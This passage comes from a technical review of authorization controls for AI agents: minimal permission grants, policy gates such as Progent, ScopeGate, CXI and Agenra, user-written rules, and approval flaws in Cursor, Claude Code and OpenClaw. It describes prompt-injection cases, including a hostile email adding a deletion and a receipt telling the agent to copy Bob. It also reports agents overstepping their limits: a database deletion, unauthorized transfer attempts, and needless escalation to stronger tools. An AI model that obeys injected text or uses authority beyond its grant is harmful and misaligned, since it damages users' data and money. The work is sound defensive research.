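*A*(*F*) = *M*(*s*₁) ∪ … ∪ *M*(*s*ₙ)

where *M*(*s*) is the set of operations that permission *s* allows. A grant is sufficient if its footprint includes every operation in the task. It is minimal if no other sufficient grant has a footprint that fits strictly inside its own. In the example, *P* and *Q* are both minimal.

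Microsoft and Google publish tables showing which permissions allow which operations. Xu grouped related operations from these tables into tasks and worked out every minimal grant for each task. On Microsoft Graph, which programs use to access Microsoft 365 data, 29.8% to 33.3% of tasks had more than one minimal grant, depending on the type of account. On Google's services the figure was 3.2%, which Xu attributes to Google's narrower permissions. Because the tasks come from the tables rather than from real agents' work, the rate at any one company could be quite different.

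One of the Google cases is reading the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. Two minimal grants allow this. One covers 286 methods (kinds of request), 144 of which change something. The other, which Google calls read-only, covers 565 methods across many more services, but by Xu's count only 61 of them change anything.

Microsoft also rates almost every permission on a scale from 1 to 4, but the scale is often too coarse to settle such cases. For the task of listing and creating records of apps' permissions, one minimal grant reaches 355 endpoints (addresses that accept requests) and another reaches 11, yet Microsoft rates both at level 4. In the two main account types, Microsoft gave equal ratings to 67.4% and 74.4% of the pairs that have no correct order, and to about 61% of the pairs in which one grant was larger.

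Models can usually pick a minimal grant of authority when told to, but they don't always pick the least risky one. Xu offered six leading models a mix of minimal and larger grants and told them to take the one that added the least authority. They picked a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. In 22.1%, however, another option was at least as good on all four measures of risk and better on at least one.

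Still, about two thirds of the Graph tasks and nearly all the Google tasks have a unique smallest grant. For the others, someone has to decide which risk matters more, and Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. Microsoft could remove many of these ties by adding permissions that cover only what the competing grants have in common.

### Deriving the grant from the task

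Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, describe software that calculates the grant. The agent first submits a plan of the tool calls it intends to make. MiniScope looks up which of the service's scopes would allow each call and chooses scopes so as to minimize

Σ cost(*v*) · *x*ᵥ

where *x*ᵥ is 1 if the grant includes scope *v* and 0 if it doesn't, and every planned call must fall under at least one chosen scope. The cost of a scope depends on how many kinds of call it allows. This always produces an answer, but the cost measure decides the ties. By a simple count of methods, the BigQuery grant with 286 methods would win, although it can change more than twice as much as its rival.

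MiniScope then asks the user to approve any scope the agent doesn't yet have. The user can approve it for one operation, for the session or permanently. MiniScope keeps the user's credentials itself and forwards only calls that the approved scopes cover. If a hostile email leads the agent to add a deletion to its plan, the user sees a request for wider access and can refuse it. MiniScope does not stop an attacker who needs only the scopes the agent already has.

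Zhu and colleagues compared the solver with language models that chose the scopes themselves. The commercial models found the smallest sufficient grant for 70% to 83% of the requests, and the open models for 20% to 34%. Scope names can be misleading. Outlook's Mail.Read, for example, looks like a subset of Mail.ReadWrite but isn't. The solver also found six connectors in ChatGPT and Claude that requested more access than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector advertised only reading, but it requested scopes that covered 50 methods, including deletion, when 32 would have been enough.

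The solver and its checks added 1% to 6% to the running time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, the user had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. Zhu and colleagues expect no harm to ordinary tasks, but they evaluated only permissions, delay and user effort and did not measure how many tasks were completed.

An agent with a scope for sending email can still email anyone. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines an agent's authority with rules about both tools and their arguments. In its example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. A language model reads the request and writes an initial policy that allows only a search for that email. The list asks the agent to send the user a summary of recent emails on Slack, so the model proposes adding the tools for reading email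 and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model restricts the posting rule to that recipient.

A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares each proposed policy with the current one. If the new policy allows no call that the old one blocked, it takes effect automatically. Otherwise somebody has to approve it. So an email that tricks the model into adding a tool for sending mail to a stranger can't widen the policy unnoticed. Only 6% of the updates needed approval.

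On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. To imitate a careless user, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every widening of the rules in this test, so most of the protection came from the language model that wrote them. When a security-conscious person reviewed the rules, no attack succeeded. They report that agents completed about as many tasks as before. On another benchmark, 3.9% of attacks still succeeded, mostly because the attackers' tools had names and descriptions much like those of legitimate tools.

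### Showing the agent what its tools can do

A policy limits which tools an agent may use, but the agent can still pick the most powerful of them. Parkinson and colleagues propose "elastic least privilege", in which the agent sees a price for each extra permission and pays it out of a budget. The agent permanently holds a small baseline of permissions. It can borrow others for a limited time, within an outer limit set by its owner, and it stops paying as soon as it gives them back. The price per minute is

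*ρ* = *s* · Σ *h*ᵢ*w*ᵢ

where *w*ᵢ is the power of permission *i* (1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering), *h*ᵢ is a surcharge for repeated requests, and *s* rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination. The forbidden combination here is the one in Meta's Rule of Two. With one of its three properties present, *s* is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The system refuses any request that would add the third, whatever the budget.

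In their example, an agent has to fix a failing build in a public code repository. It has already read issues written by strangers, so reading the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units per minute. Write access adds a second property, which raises the rate to 3 × (1 + 3) = 12. The agent reads for six minutes to find the fault, borrows write access for another six, and returns both permissions, using 93 units in total. Borrowing both for 20 minutes from the start would have used 240.

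In a second example, a planted instruction tells the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent gets read access to eight private repositories before its remaining budget is too small for another, and a fixed prohibition blocks it from publishing anything. The budget limits how much private code the agent can reach, but the prohibition prevents the leak. The prohibition would also block a user who wanted to move private code to a public repository, unless the owner made an exception. These figures come from a simulation with illustrative numbers, so they are not evidence that the idea works. The guarantees also require every credential to pass through the system, and the token that the PocketOS agent found in a file would not have done so.

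Parkinson and colleagues tested whether cost labels on tools change an agent's behaviour when there is no budget or enforcement. They used the 544 scenarios in which an agent may turn to a stronger tool when a weaker one fails, and added a short label to each tool's description, such as "administer, cost 9/10". In other runs they told the agent to prefer the least privilege and to retry before escalating, either instead of adding the labels or as well. The table shows the share of scenarios that the agent completed without using a stronger tool.

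| Model | Neither | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.8% | 21.5% | 39.5% | 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.5% | 14.2% | 19.9% | 30.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 3.9% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.9% | 52.4% | 68.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.1% | 41.4% | 63.4% | 51.8% |

Labels alone mostly delayed the use of stronger tools. With them, Qwen3.5-397B turned to a stronger tool before trying all the weaker ones in 19.1% of scenarios, down from 38.4%. But it often tried each weaker tool once and then moved to a stronger one, so it still used a stronger tool in 73.0% of scenarios. With both the labels and the instruction, that share fell to 39.3%. The advice to retry probably explains much of the difference.

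For most models, labels changed the overall completion rate by about five points or less. DeepSeek-v3.2 gained 10 points, while Llama-3.1-8B fell from 82.0% to 45.2% because it called non-existent tools in about three times as many scenarios. Irrelevant labels about response times didn't reduce premature escalation in any model, so the content of the labels matters. Labels are easy to add, but a company would need to write them itself or get them from a source it trusts, because an attacker could label a dangerous tool as harmless.

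### Training the model to use less

Tu and Tu tried to make restraint a habit of the model. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on 1,500 tasks, and their checking program measured the authority it used along six dimensions, including changing data, reading secrets and affecting things outside the test environment. Each task had an allowance for each dimension, and the excess was

*Δ* = max(*z*_used − *z*_needed, 0)

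calculated separately for each dimension. The model earned reward for completing the task and gathering the necessary evidence, and lost reward for excess authority. Using less than the allowance earned nothing extra, so the model had no reason to avoid access that the task really required.

In the best of three training attempts, the share of runs on 500 new tasks that succeeded without excess authority or other violations rose from 64.36% to 98.48%. Runs that succeeded but used excess authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. The trained model completed 99.27% of runs, so the improvement didn't come from abandoning tasks. On a smaller set of tasks, the best attempt reached 97.63%, the other two about 86%, and the untrained model 61.65%.

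The habit carried over poorly to unfamiliar situations. In the scenarios with failing tools, the trained model made over-privileged choices 45.0% of the time, compared with 45.2% before training. Tu and Tu then trained it on another 400 tasks, half of them modelled on that kind of failure, and the rate fell to 38.05%. An instruction to use the least privilege lowered it further, to 26.65%. A company would therefore have to train for the kinds of situation its agents meet, and even then the model would often choose a stronger tool than necessary. Tu and Tu recommend keeping permission checks and sandboxes.

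### Letting users write the rules

Users could set an agent's limits themselves, since they know best what they want it to do. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who didn't work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as handling email and arranging a trip to the airport. The day's tasks required eleven of these actions, while the other seven went beyond the tasks, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass.

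One group approved or refused each action. For a second group, a model approved eight actions and referred the other ten to the user. A third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Approve each action | Automatic review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
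| Average number of questions | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreaching actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average total time | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The participants who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After correction for multiple comparisons, they differed reliably from the group that approved each action, but not from the group with automatic review. They blocked less mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then usually said yes. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never" for actions involving private information, although none of those actions was necessary.

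Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Yan counted any action the assigned tasks didn't call for as overreach, but a traveller may welcome an offer of insurance, and all 31 people in this group who were asked let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight. Others are harder to defend. In 56 cases, participants were asked about an action that they had said before the simulation the assistant should never take, and they approved it in 24. The participants had no real money or data at stake, which may have made them less cautious.

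"Never" rules blocked only 11 of the 385 required actions in this group, and Yan reports that completion of required actions stayed high in all three groups. The automatic review asked about ten actions, including all seven overreaching ones. If it had refused all ten, it would have blocked those seven along with three required actions.

Rules like these also need software that can identify a tool's category. Yan had Claude Sonnet 5 label 120 tools from their names, descriptions and input formats, and compared the results with labels that three people had agreed on. The model got the main action right for 90.0% of the tools and the complete set of action labels right for 72.5%. Keyword matching got the complete set right for only 43.3%. On the 100 tools that Yan had not used to refine the instructions, the model got the complete set right for 69.0%.

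With a simulated "never" rule for each category, the classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked and stopped 4% that it shouldn't have. Yan included many ambiguous tools on purpose, so the error rate on everyday tools may be lower. But deceptive descriptions could also cause errors, which Yan did not test. These errors don't affect the participants' results because their simulation used fixed categories that Yan had checked by hand.

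### When the task is too vague

The main objection to setting a grant in advance is that a task's wording often doesn't determine which permissions it needs. A request to "sort out my trip next week" might require only a calendar, or it might require a credit card. Surapani and colleagues point out that software can misread such a request, and that someone who manipulates the prompt can use it to request a broader grant than the user intended. In Shi and colleagues' example, nobody could have listed the right permissions at the start, because the actual task was in Alice's email.

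The usual reply is that an agent's permissions can change during a task. Progent revises its policy after each tool call, elastic least privilege grants permissions for minutes at a time, and MiniScope calculates which permissions are missing whenever the plan changes. Shi and colleagues found that a policy written once from the user's request already stopped many attacks, because many requests are clear enough to base a policy on. Allowing updates improved both security and task completion, even when every expansion of permissions was approved automatically.

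Deciding step by step also doesn't have to produce a larger final grant. Xu simulated 23,448 sequences of calls to Google services, taking the narrowest minimal grant at each step. In 98.8% to 99.5% of them, the final grant was as small as if the software had known the whole sequence from the start. Results may be worse with Microsoft's permissions, which overlap more.

A permission that was appropriate when the agent received it can become too broad once the agent has finished using it. *CreepScope* (2026) makes this distinction: "Pointwise authorization and lifecycle least privilege are different properties." MiniScope, for example, keeps every scope the user has approved for the session when it calculates what else the agent needs, so the agent's access can only grow until the session ends or the user revokes something. Progent can remove permissions while the agent is working, and elastic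 least privilege grants temporary permissions that are revoked when they expire.

Widening a grant is harder to do safely, because the request for more access may come from an attacker's text. Somebody has to tell those requests from legitimate ones, and Yan's participants did this poorly even though their rules had spared them many of the questions. Asking people less often reduces their work but doesn't by itself make them more careful.

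*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a system that limits how far a coding agent's grant can widen. Before the agent reads any files or tool results, CapScope predicts what the task will need and uses the prediction to set a ceiling on authority for the whole task. Helper agents get their authority from within that ceiling. Text that the agent reads later can't influence the ceiling, but the ceiling may also exclude legitimate needs that only emerge from that text. It is therefore best suited to operations that tasks rarely need unexpectedly, such as deleting a database or changing the account that receives a company's payments.

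## What should be checked before an agent's action may run?

Even a narrow grant covers many possible actions. A support agent allowed to issue refunds could pay a customer $40 for an order that a colleague refunded an hour ago. To decide whether a particular refund should go through, a program has to examine the call itself, including its argument values, just before the call runs.

### What admissibility means

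Fernandez (2026), in *Atomic Decision Boundaries*, defines admissibility as a predicate, a function that is either true or false:

Adm(*s*, *a*) ∈ {true, false}

where *s* is the state of the system and *a* is an action. The action is admissible in that state if the value is true. In Fernandez's example, an agent may write to a file only if nobody has locked the file and some of the quota is left. If another program locks the file, the same write becomes inadmissible, even though the agent still has the same permissions and makes the same request. Likewise, the $40 refund is admissible before the colleague's refund and inadmissible after it.

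A program can't always determine whether an action is admissible. Fernandez therefore gives the decision three possible outcomes: allow, refuse, or escalate, which pauses the action until a supervisor decides. The program may allow only admissible actions and refuse only inadmissible ones, so it has to escalate any action it can't classify.

Authentication establishes who is making a request, but as Surapani and colleagues explain, an agent with a valid token may still lack the user's authority for a particular action. Having a tool available doesn't establish that authority either. The agent frameworks that Mellafe Zuvic audited check that a tool exists, but by default they don't check whether the agent may use it with the values in a given call.

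Whether an action is admissible also doesn't depend on why the model attempted it. Mellafe Zuvic points out that a call to redirect a merchant's payouts looks the same whether a hostile email prompted it or somebody tampered with the model beforehand. A check on the call can refuse it without determining the cause. A benign purpose doesn't make a call admissible either. The PocketOS agent was apparently trying to fix a mismatch when it deleted the database. The choice of model does affect how often the check is needed. In a companion test of 27 models, the 12 cheaper ones attempted an unauthorized action in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for the 15 flagship models.

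Some practitioners use "admissible" differently. In *RFC-0017*, a draft protocol for governing agents' actions, Tannenbaum (2026) calls an action admissible if it is valid in principle when the governing program evaluates it. The action isn't ready to run until a second check, "binding", tests whether it is still valid in the state at execution time. Fernandez defines admissibility by the state in which the action takes effect, and proves that a separate, earlier check can't guarantee it if other programs can change the state in between.

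### One refund, five checks

ScopeGate, the program that blocked the redirected payout in Mellafe Zuvic's test, is a simple gate of this kind. Suppose a support agent proposes a $40 refund to a customer's account, and the merchant allows refunds up to $100.

The first stage of ScopeGate, scope, checks whether the merchant's policy lists the refund tool and blocks any unlisted tool. The authorization stage then compares the arguments with lists of permitted values, so the customer's account has to be on the merchant's list. The third stage, the money ceiling, requires the amount to be a finite number between zero and $100.

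The fourth stage concerns idempotency, which means that repeating a request has no further effect. The policy can require a key that identifies the refund and stays the same if the agent sends the request again. ScopeGate only checks that the surrounding software has supplied a key. The payment service has to recognize a repeated key and ignore the second request, so that a retry after a lost connection doesn't pay the customer twice. The last stage, default deny, allows the refund only if it has passed every other stage. ScopeGate also refuses the refund if any error occurs during the check.

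Small details in such rules matter. An early ScopeGate prototype checked only whether the amount was greater than the ceiling. The special value NaN ("not a number"), which programs use for undefined results, passed this check because it isn't greater than any ceiling. ScopeGate now requires the amount to lie within the allowed range, so it rejects NaN.

Mellafe Zuvic tried 48 ways of getting a forbidden call past ScopeGate, such as look-alike letters, invisible characters and strange numbers, and none worked. In another test, the model GLM-5.2 had 40 attempts and was told the reason for each refusal. It produced 29 unauthorized calls, and ScopeGate refused them all. The evidence that ScopeGate allows legitimate calls is weaker. It allowed all ten harmless calls in the main control test, but a gate that wrongly refused a quarter of such calls would still allow all ten about 6% of the time.

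The policy has to come from the merchant. Mellafe Zuvic rules out any policy entry derived from a model's output, even one drafted in advance, because an injected instruction could otherwise change the policy along with the call. This is stricter than Progent, where a model writes the rules, and it makes more work for people. The merchant's rules are also likely to be general, since nobody there can write a new policy for every request. For example, ScopeGate would pass a $90 refund to a listed customer who was owed $9.

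*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) describes a way to tie the limits to the user's request. If a user asks for a new entry of 23.50 and the agent's call contains 2350, the system refuses the call or asks for clarification. If a user asks to see this period's records, the system hides the export tool, even though the agent's scopes would allow an export. This would catch the $90 refund if the user had stated the amount. It wouldn't help much with "refund what we owe her", because the amount has to come from other data.

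A gate also can't stop a payment if the agent can reach the payment service another way. *Bounded Agents* (2026) puts the check in a gateway between the agent's software and the services it calls, so actions the gateway refuses never reach the service. The gateway supplements the service's own access control. A gateway would have stopped the PocketOS deletion only if the network had blocked direct connections to Railway.

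*Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) proposes having a separate program hold the credentials, as MiniScope does. It also cites a measurement of 7,973 live remote MCP servers, about 41% of which offered their tools without authentication. An agent can call those tools without a credential, so keeping credentials away from the agent isn't enough.

### Separate authority for each value

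Checking a call's values against a list of permitted values doesn't show who chose them. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, gives the example of a coding agent that reads the log of an automated build, which an attacker may be able to influence. The log may determine which file the agent repairs, but text in the log shouldn't be able to mark the repair as approved, even though "approved" is a valid value for that field.

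Santos-Grueiro's system, CXI, requires separate authority for each protected field, for the effect of the call and for making the call at all. It has six steps:

1. The gate puts the proposed action into a standard form, called a manifest, and ties every later authorization to it.
2. It checks what influenced the value of each protected field. A file path from the log passes only if trusted code has validated it and released it for that one field.
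3. If the call contains something that the receiving system will interpret, such as a patch or a database command, the gate checks that trusted code has authorized its exact effect. For a patch, that means the precise changes to the files, starting from a particular version.
4. It checks that the agent may make this call now, taking into account earlier calls and retries.
5. It uses up that permission, so that the agent can't use it for a second call, and receives a lease, which is a go-ahead for this action.
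6. It runs the action through the guarded route only.

In 192 constructed cases, checking only the format of the call let every unauthorized action run. CXI stopped them all and still allowed the harmless actions. In a smaller test of 20 attacks, a simplified system that tracked the origin of each argument stopped 12. Another, which limited what could fill each field but kept no record of used permissions, stopped 10. CXI stopped all 20. Santos-Grueiro warns that the simplified systems don't represent CaMeL, FIDES or other published designs, so the test is more useful as evidence that the parts of CXI stop different attacks than as a comparison with those designs.

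CXI ran into more problems on live coding tasks. In 400 episodes, it let no unauthorized action through, and the agents safely completed 231 tasks. In 73 of the other episodes, the software couldn't parse the model's output. In 61, CXI refused the proposed effect because it had no authorization, and in 35 the action ran but didn't solve the task. Some of the 61 refusals may have been correct, but the totals don't separate those from legitimate repairs that CXI blocked.

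The policy also takes a lot of work. It classifies 149 fields across 24 kinds of sink, and 141 tests cover the code that validates values. The first audit found 18 faults, nine of them serious. Some let ordinary text count as approval, and others failed to limit a released value to one field. Each request in the AgentDojo tests took 9 to 15 seconds with models that run on a provider's servers, because separate model calls read the untrusted text and fill in the protected fields.

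Even under a correct policy, a patch can change only the authorized files in the authorized way and still contain a bug. In an audit of 40 tasks that all passed CXI's checks, 11 still needed human review, for example because a test was missing.

### Checking effects instead of tools

Wei and Xiong want the grant itself to list effects, such as "disclose this summary to Alice", instead of tools. Each tool then needs an effect contract, a signed description of everything that a given call might cause. A call *c* can run only if

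*κ*(*c*) ⊆ *C*

where *κ*(*c*) is the set of effects in the contract for that call and *C* is the set of effects that the grant allows. An email to Bob and an email to Alice use the same tool, but they have different effects, and the grant may include only one of them.

This is one part of a larger authority test, Permit(*π*, *γ*, *σ*), which takes a plan *π*, a grant *γ* and the current state *σ*. All the plan's effects must be in *C*. The gate checks each call again just before it runs, in case the plan or the tool has changed. Any conditions on the grant, such as a manager's approval, must be met, and the data may go only where its labels allow. The system must also be able to reserve whatever the call will use up, such as money from a budget.

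Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize quarterly expenses and send the summary to the user's manager, Alice. The assistant could write the summary locally or send the receipts to an outside service for analysis. The grant doesn't allow disclosing the receipts to that service, so the system offers the local plan first. One of the receipts contains the text "also copy finance-bob". If the assistant follows it, the gate refuses the call because the email would disclose the summary to Bob. But if the user had named both Alice and Bob as possible recipients, the text in the receipt could have determined which of them received the summary.

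Wei and Xiong prove that text the agent reads can never lead to an effect outside the grant, assuming that each call's contract lists all its effects and that every effect must pass through a gate. This holds because the gate permits a call only if its whole contract lies within the grant. If the maker of an email tool starts sending copies of messages to an advertising company without changing the tool's name or arguments, the old contract would be false and the gate would allow a disclosure that the user never granted. Wei and Xiong therefore tie each signed contract to one version of a service and refuse calls to any other version.

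Cautious contracts can block legitimate work. If an email service can't certify how the recipient changes the effect, the contract has to cover every possible recipient. The gate then blocks even the email to Alice, because the contract includes disclosures that her grant doesn't cover. Wei and Xiong also want fresh human approval for effects that nobody can undo, such as payments and disclosures, which would often interrupt an email assistant. They haven't measured a deployed version, so it's unknown how often it would block or interrupt ordinary work.

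### Rules that keep count

In *Agenra*, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) built a gate that keeps a record of earlier calls. In their main example, an agent may send the public parts of a private report to Alice once. The gate checks that the text came from the tool that removes private fields and that the address is the one a designated directory returned for Alice. The user's permissions and the application's limits must also both allow the send.

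Agenra blocks any data flow that no rule allows, and a matching deny rule overrides an allow rule. The application can also require a person's approval, and the call then waits for a permit. A permit covers one exact call, so the agent can't edit the summary after approval and then send it. Agenra uses up the permit and the quota before the mail tool runs. If the mail server then fails, the agent can't try again, even if Alice received nothing. This prevents duplicates but also blocks some legitimate retries.

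The core that makes these decisions is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs about programs. The proofs cover the functions that run in the deployed gate, but not the Python code that translates the policy and passes calls to the core. They also assume that calls arrive one at a time and that tools do only what their descriptions declare.

A verified gate can still enforce the wrong policy. Without the rule about where the text came from, the agent could send Alice any public text. Even with that rule, it could run an attacker's document through the tool that removes private fields and send the result, using up the only permitted send. Requiring the tool's input to be the original report closes this gap, but someone has to think of adding that rule. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues acknowledge that the gate can't infer such requirements from what the user meant.

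Widening a permission later can also block a legitimate task and allow a forbidden one. Suppose an agent may delete file A and file B once each, and the gate searches its permissions in order. The first permission covers B and the second covers A. Someone then widens the first to cover either file. If the agent deletes A first, the gate uses up the first permission, and the remaining one doesn't cover B. The agent could also use both permissions to delete A twice, which the original policy didn't allow.

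Agenra can check whether a new policy still permits every sequence of calls that the old one did. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues wrote 51 policy changes to test this. Agenra certified all 21 that preserved the old sequences and none of the 30 that didn't. It also certified a change that let the agent send the report more times, since every old sequence still worked. That change allows a second email to Alice, so a company needs a separate check for effects it wants to forbid.

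### What a $5,000 contest showed

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports on a gate that faced human attackers. The gate uses the Open Agent Passport, a signed credential listing an agent's capabilities and limits. Before every tool call, a program compares the call with the passport and the rules for that kind of action. It first checks for reasons to refuse the call, then whether a person has to approve it, and otherwise allows it. The published version doesn't yet implement the pause for approval.

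Uchibeke's company ran a public contest in which people tried to persuade an AI banking agent to make unauthorized transfers. By March 2026, the gate had made 4,437 decisions in 1,151 sessions. On the easiest level, where the policy allowed any recipient and set high limits, 74.6% of 788 attempts succeeded. None of the 879 attempts succeeded on the hardest level, which had a restrictive policy and a $5,000 prize.

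Both levels used the same model and the same gate, so the comparison is between two policies, not between having a gate and having none. On the easiest level, the gate allowed 581 of the 586 calls that reached it, so the successes mostly show that attackers could persuade the model. Participants also chose which level to attempt, and those who chose the hardest tended to be more persistent.

The result on the hardest level is difficult to interpret because Uchibeke describes its policy in two ways. In one description, the agent has "zero capabilities, $0 limit", so no transfer could succeed, even a legitimate one, and removing the transfer tool would have worked just as well. In the other, the policy allowed transfers to listed recipients within set limits. That would be a better test, but Uchibeke doesn't report how many legitimate transfers got through. The most common reason for refusal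 across the whole contest, in 1,453 of 2,419 cases, was that the agent lacked the capability, which fits the first description better.

The contest provides good evidence that attackers couldn't get past the gate by persuading the model. In several sessions they convinced the model that a transfer was legitimate and urgent, and the gate still blocked it. But the gate checks each call separately, so an attacker limited to small transfers could make many of them unless the policy also keeps a running total, as Agenra's quotas and Wei and Xiong's reservations do.

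The check is fast enough for most agents. It took a median of 53 milliseconds over 1,000 requests, excluding network time. Running it locally took 174 milliseconds, mostly because it had to start a Python program each time. Uchibeke founded the company that develops and runs this gate, and nobody outside the company has repeated the contest.

### Measuring what a gate would have allowed

Testing a gate by attacking the agent can only show how the gate handles calls the agent makes. If the model ignores a planted instruction, the attacker's call never reaches the gate, and the test counts as a success even if the gate would have allowed that call. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore sends calls to the gate directly. It replays part of a task's correct solution, submits a possible next call and records whether the gate would allow it.

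One task that Sharma and colleagues used comes from AgentDojo's banking setting. A user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent. The correct call changes payment 7 from 1,100 to 1,200. They also tested calls that the task doesn't need, such as changing the rent to 0.01, checking the account balance, or sending another regular payment to an attacker's account. Across AgentDojo's 97 tasks, they produced 10,471 tests, including calls that a gate should allow.

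They weight the unneeded calls by the harm that each could do. A reversible read counts as 1, and an irreversible action that involves money or another person counts as 27. The main score, leakage, is

*L* = Σ *w*(*c*) · *d*(*c*) / Σ *w*(*c*)

where both sums run over the unneeded calls, *w*(*c*) is the weight of call *c*, and *d*(*c*) is 1 if the gate allows the call and 0 if it doesn't. If a gate allows three harmless reads and refuses one bank transfer, its leakage is 3/30, or 10%. If it refuses the reads and allows the transfer, its leakage is 90%.

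The table shows results for five defences, all with Claude Sonnet 5 writing the policy or making the decisions. The two that are new here are Permission Assistant, which uses a model to judge each call against the user's request, and AC4A, which has a model write one policy at the start of each task. A legitimate call is one that the task needs or could reasonably involve.

| Defence | Leakage | Legitimate calls refused | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
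|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 8.8% | 85.6% | 74.2% |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 41.5% | 86.6% | 64.9% |
| Progent | 10.3% | 22.7% | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 30.9% | 85.6% | 50.5% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 30.1% | 1.3–2.5% | 92.4% | 89.0% |

The first four have similar leakage but vary widely in how much legitimate work they refuse. Progent and AC4A differ by less than one percentage point in leakage, yet agents completed 87.6% of the tasks with Progent and only 50.5% with AC4A. So a company can't assume a gate that refuses more legitimate work is safer.

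Auto mode leaked much more and interfered much less. It is meant to block destructive or irreversible actions and those directed outside the user's environment, not to refuse a read just because the task doesn't need it. Its leakage rises to 53.7% when calls are not weighted by harm, so it allowed a larger share of minor calls than of serious ones. Sharma and colleagues could score it only on the calls that its own agent agreed to make, and its refusal figures come from an even smaller set.

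In the rent task, for example, Progent and AC4A allowed the correct amount, but they also allowed 0 and 0.01. CaMeL refused every amount, including the correct one. Permission Assistant allowed only the correct amount, 1,200, although its input didn't include the landlord's notice. It presumably allowed 1,200 because that is a plausible rent, so it might also have allowed another plausible figure from an attacker.

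Sharma and colleagues also tested two simple sets of rules for comparison. One allowed any call to a tool that the task needed, whatever the arguments, and had a leakage of 35.5%. The other allowed only the exact arguments in the correct solution, and had a leakage of 0.2% while still letting through 91% of the calls that the tasks required. Strict rules can therefore leave an agent able to work, but these were taken from the correct solutions, and a real policy has to be written before anyone knows those. In all five defences, a model either wrote the policy or judged the calls directly, so the figures don't show how a gate with rules written by people, such as ScopeGate, would do.

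The order of the first four defences in the table isn't reliable. In three identical runs, AC4A's leakage varied between 9.6% and 13.6%, because the model wrote a different policy each time. AgentDojo's own scoring confirms only 27% of the labels marking calls as needed or unneeded, and the rest depend on rules that Sharma and colleagues devised. If an agent could solve a task with a tool that isn't in the standard solution, the test would count that tool as unneeded.

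Sharma and colleagues' figures support checking each action against the current state. When they stopped Progent from revising its policy during a task, its leakage rose from 10.3% to 16.1%, while the share of required calls it allowed hardly changed. The revisions also caused some mistakes. For 16 calls, Progent's decision depended on the order of the agent's earlier steps, although either order was correct for the task.

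## Why can an approved action still be unauthorised?

When a gate can't determine whether to allow a call, it usually refers the call to a person, and the call runs once that person approves it. The resulting action may still be unauthorised, either because the approval never covered it or because something changed between the approval and the action.

Suppose a manager approves a $40 refund to one customer. If the software records only that the manager approved use of the refund tool, the agent could use that approval to pay $400 to somebody else. Software that records the exact refund can refuse the $400 payment because it doesn't match the record. But if a colleague refunds the same order by hand while the approved call is waiting, the call still matches the record, and the customer could be refunded twice.

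### Seventeen fixed flaws

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories, which are public notices about flaws that a product's makers have fixed. The products are the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code, and OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines. In 12 cases the approval never covered the action that ran, and in the other five the approval went out of date.

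A user can connect several machines to OpenClaw and approve a command for one of them. OSV's *OpenClaw* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, reports that the approval did not have to identify the machine. Someone with approval to delete old files on a test server could have run the same command on the live one without changing anything after the approval. The fixed version stores the machine's identity with the approval and blocks the command on any other machine.

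Another flaw let OpenClaw run a script that had been rewritten after a user approved the command to run it. The command's text had not changed, so the approval still applied, even though the user had never seen the script's new contents. According to GitLab's *OpenClaw's system.run approvals did not bind mutable script operands* (2026), the first fix, on 7 March, covered shell scripts and a few other kinds. A day later, the maintainers found that it missed scripts for Bun and Deno, two programs that run JavaScript. The complete fix, on 9 March, compares the file with a snapshot of the approved version before running it.

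An approval can also go out of date when the approved item changes. A Cursor user who joined a shared project could approve an MCP server listed in the project's configuration file. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), anyone who could edit that file could later replace the server's entry with a harmful command, and Cursor would run it without asking again. Since version 1.3, Cursor asks for a new approval when the entry changes.

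Some of the 12 approvals that never covered the action failed because the user saw incomplete information. In one Cursor case and one OpenClaw case, the approval screen left out some of the command's arguments, so even a careful reader couldn't have known what would run. Others failed because the software stored the approval in a way that also matched things the user hadn't approved. OpenClaw, for example, let an approval for one exact command cover the same program with different arguments. Claude Code let users pin a plugin to one exact version of its code, but could instead load the latest code from a branch with the same name as that version.

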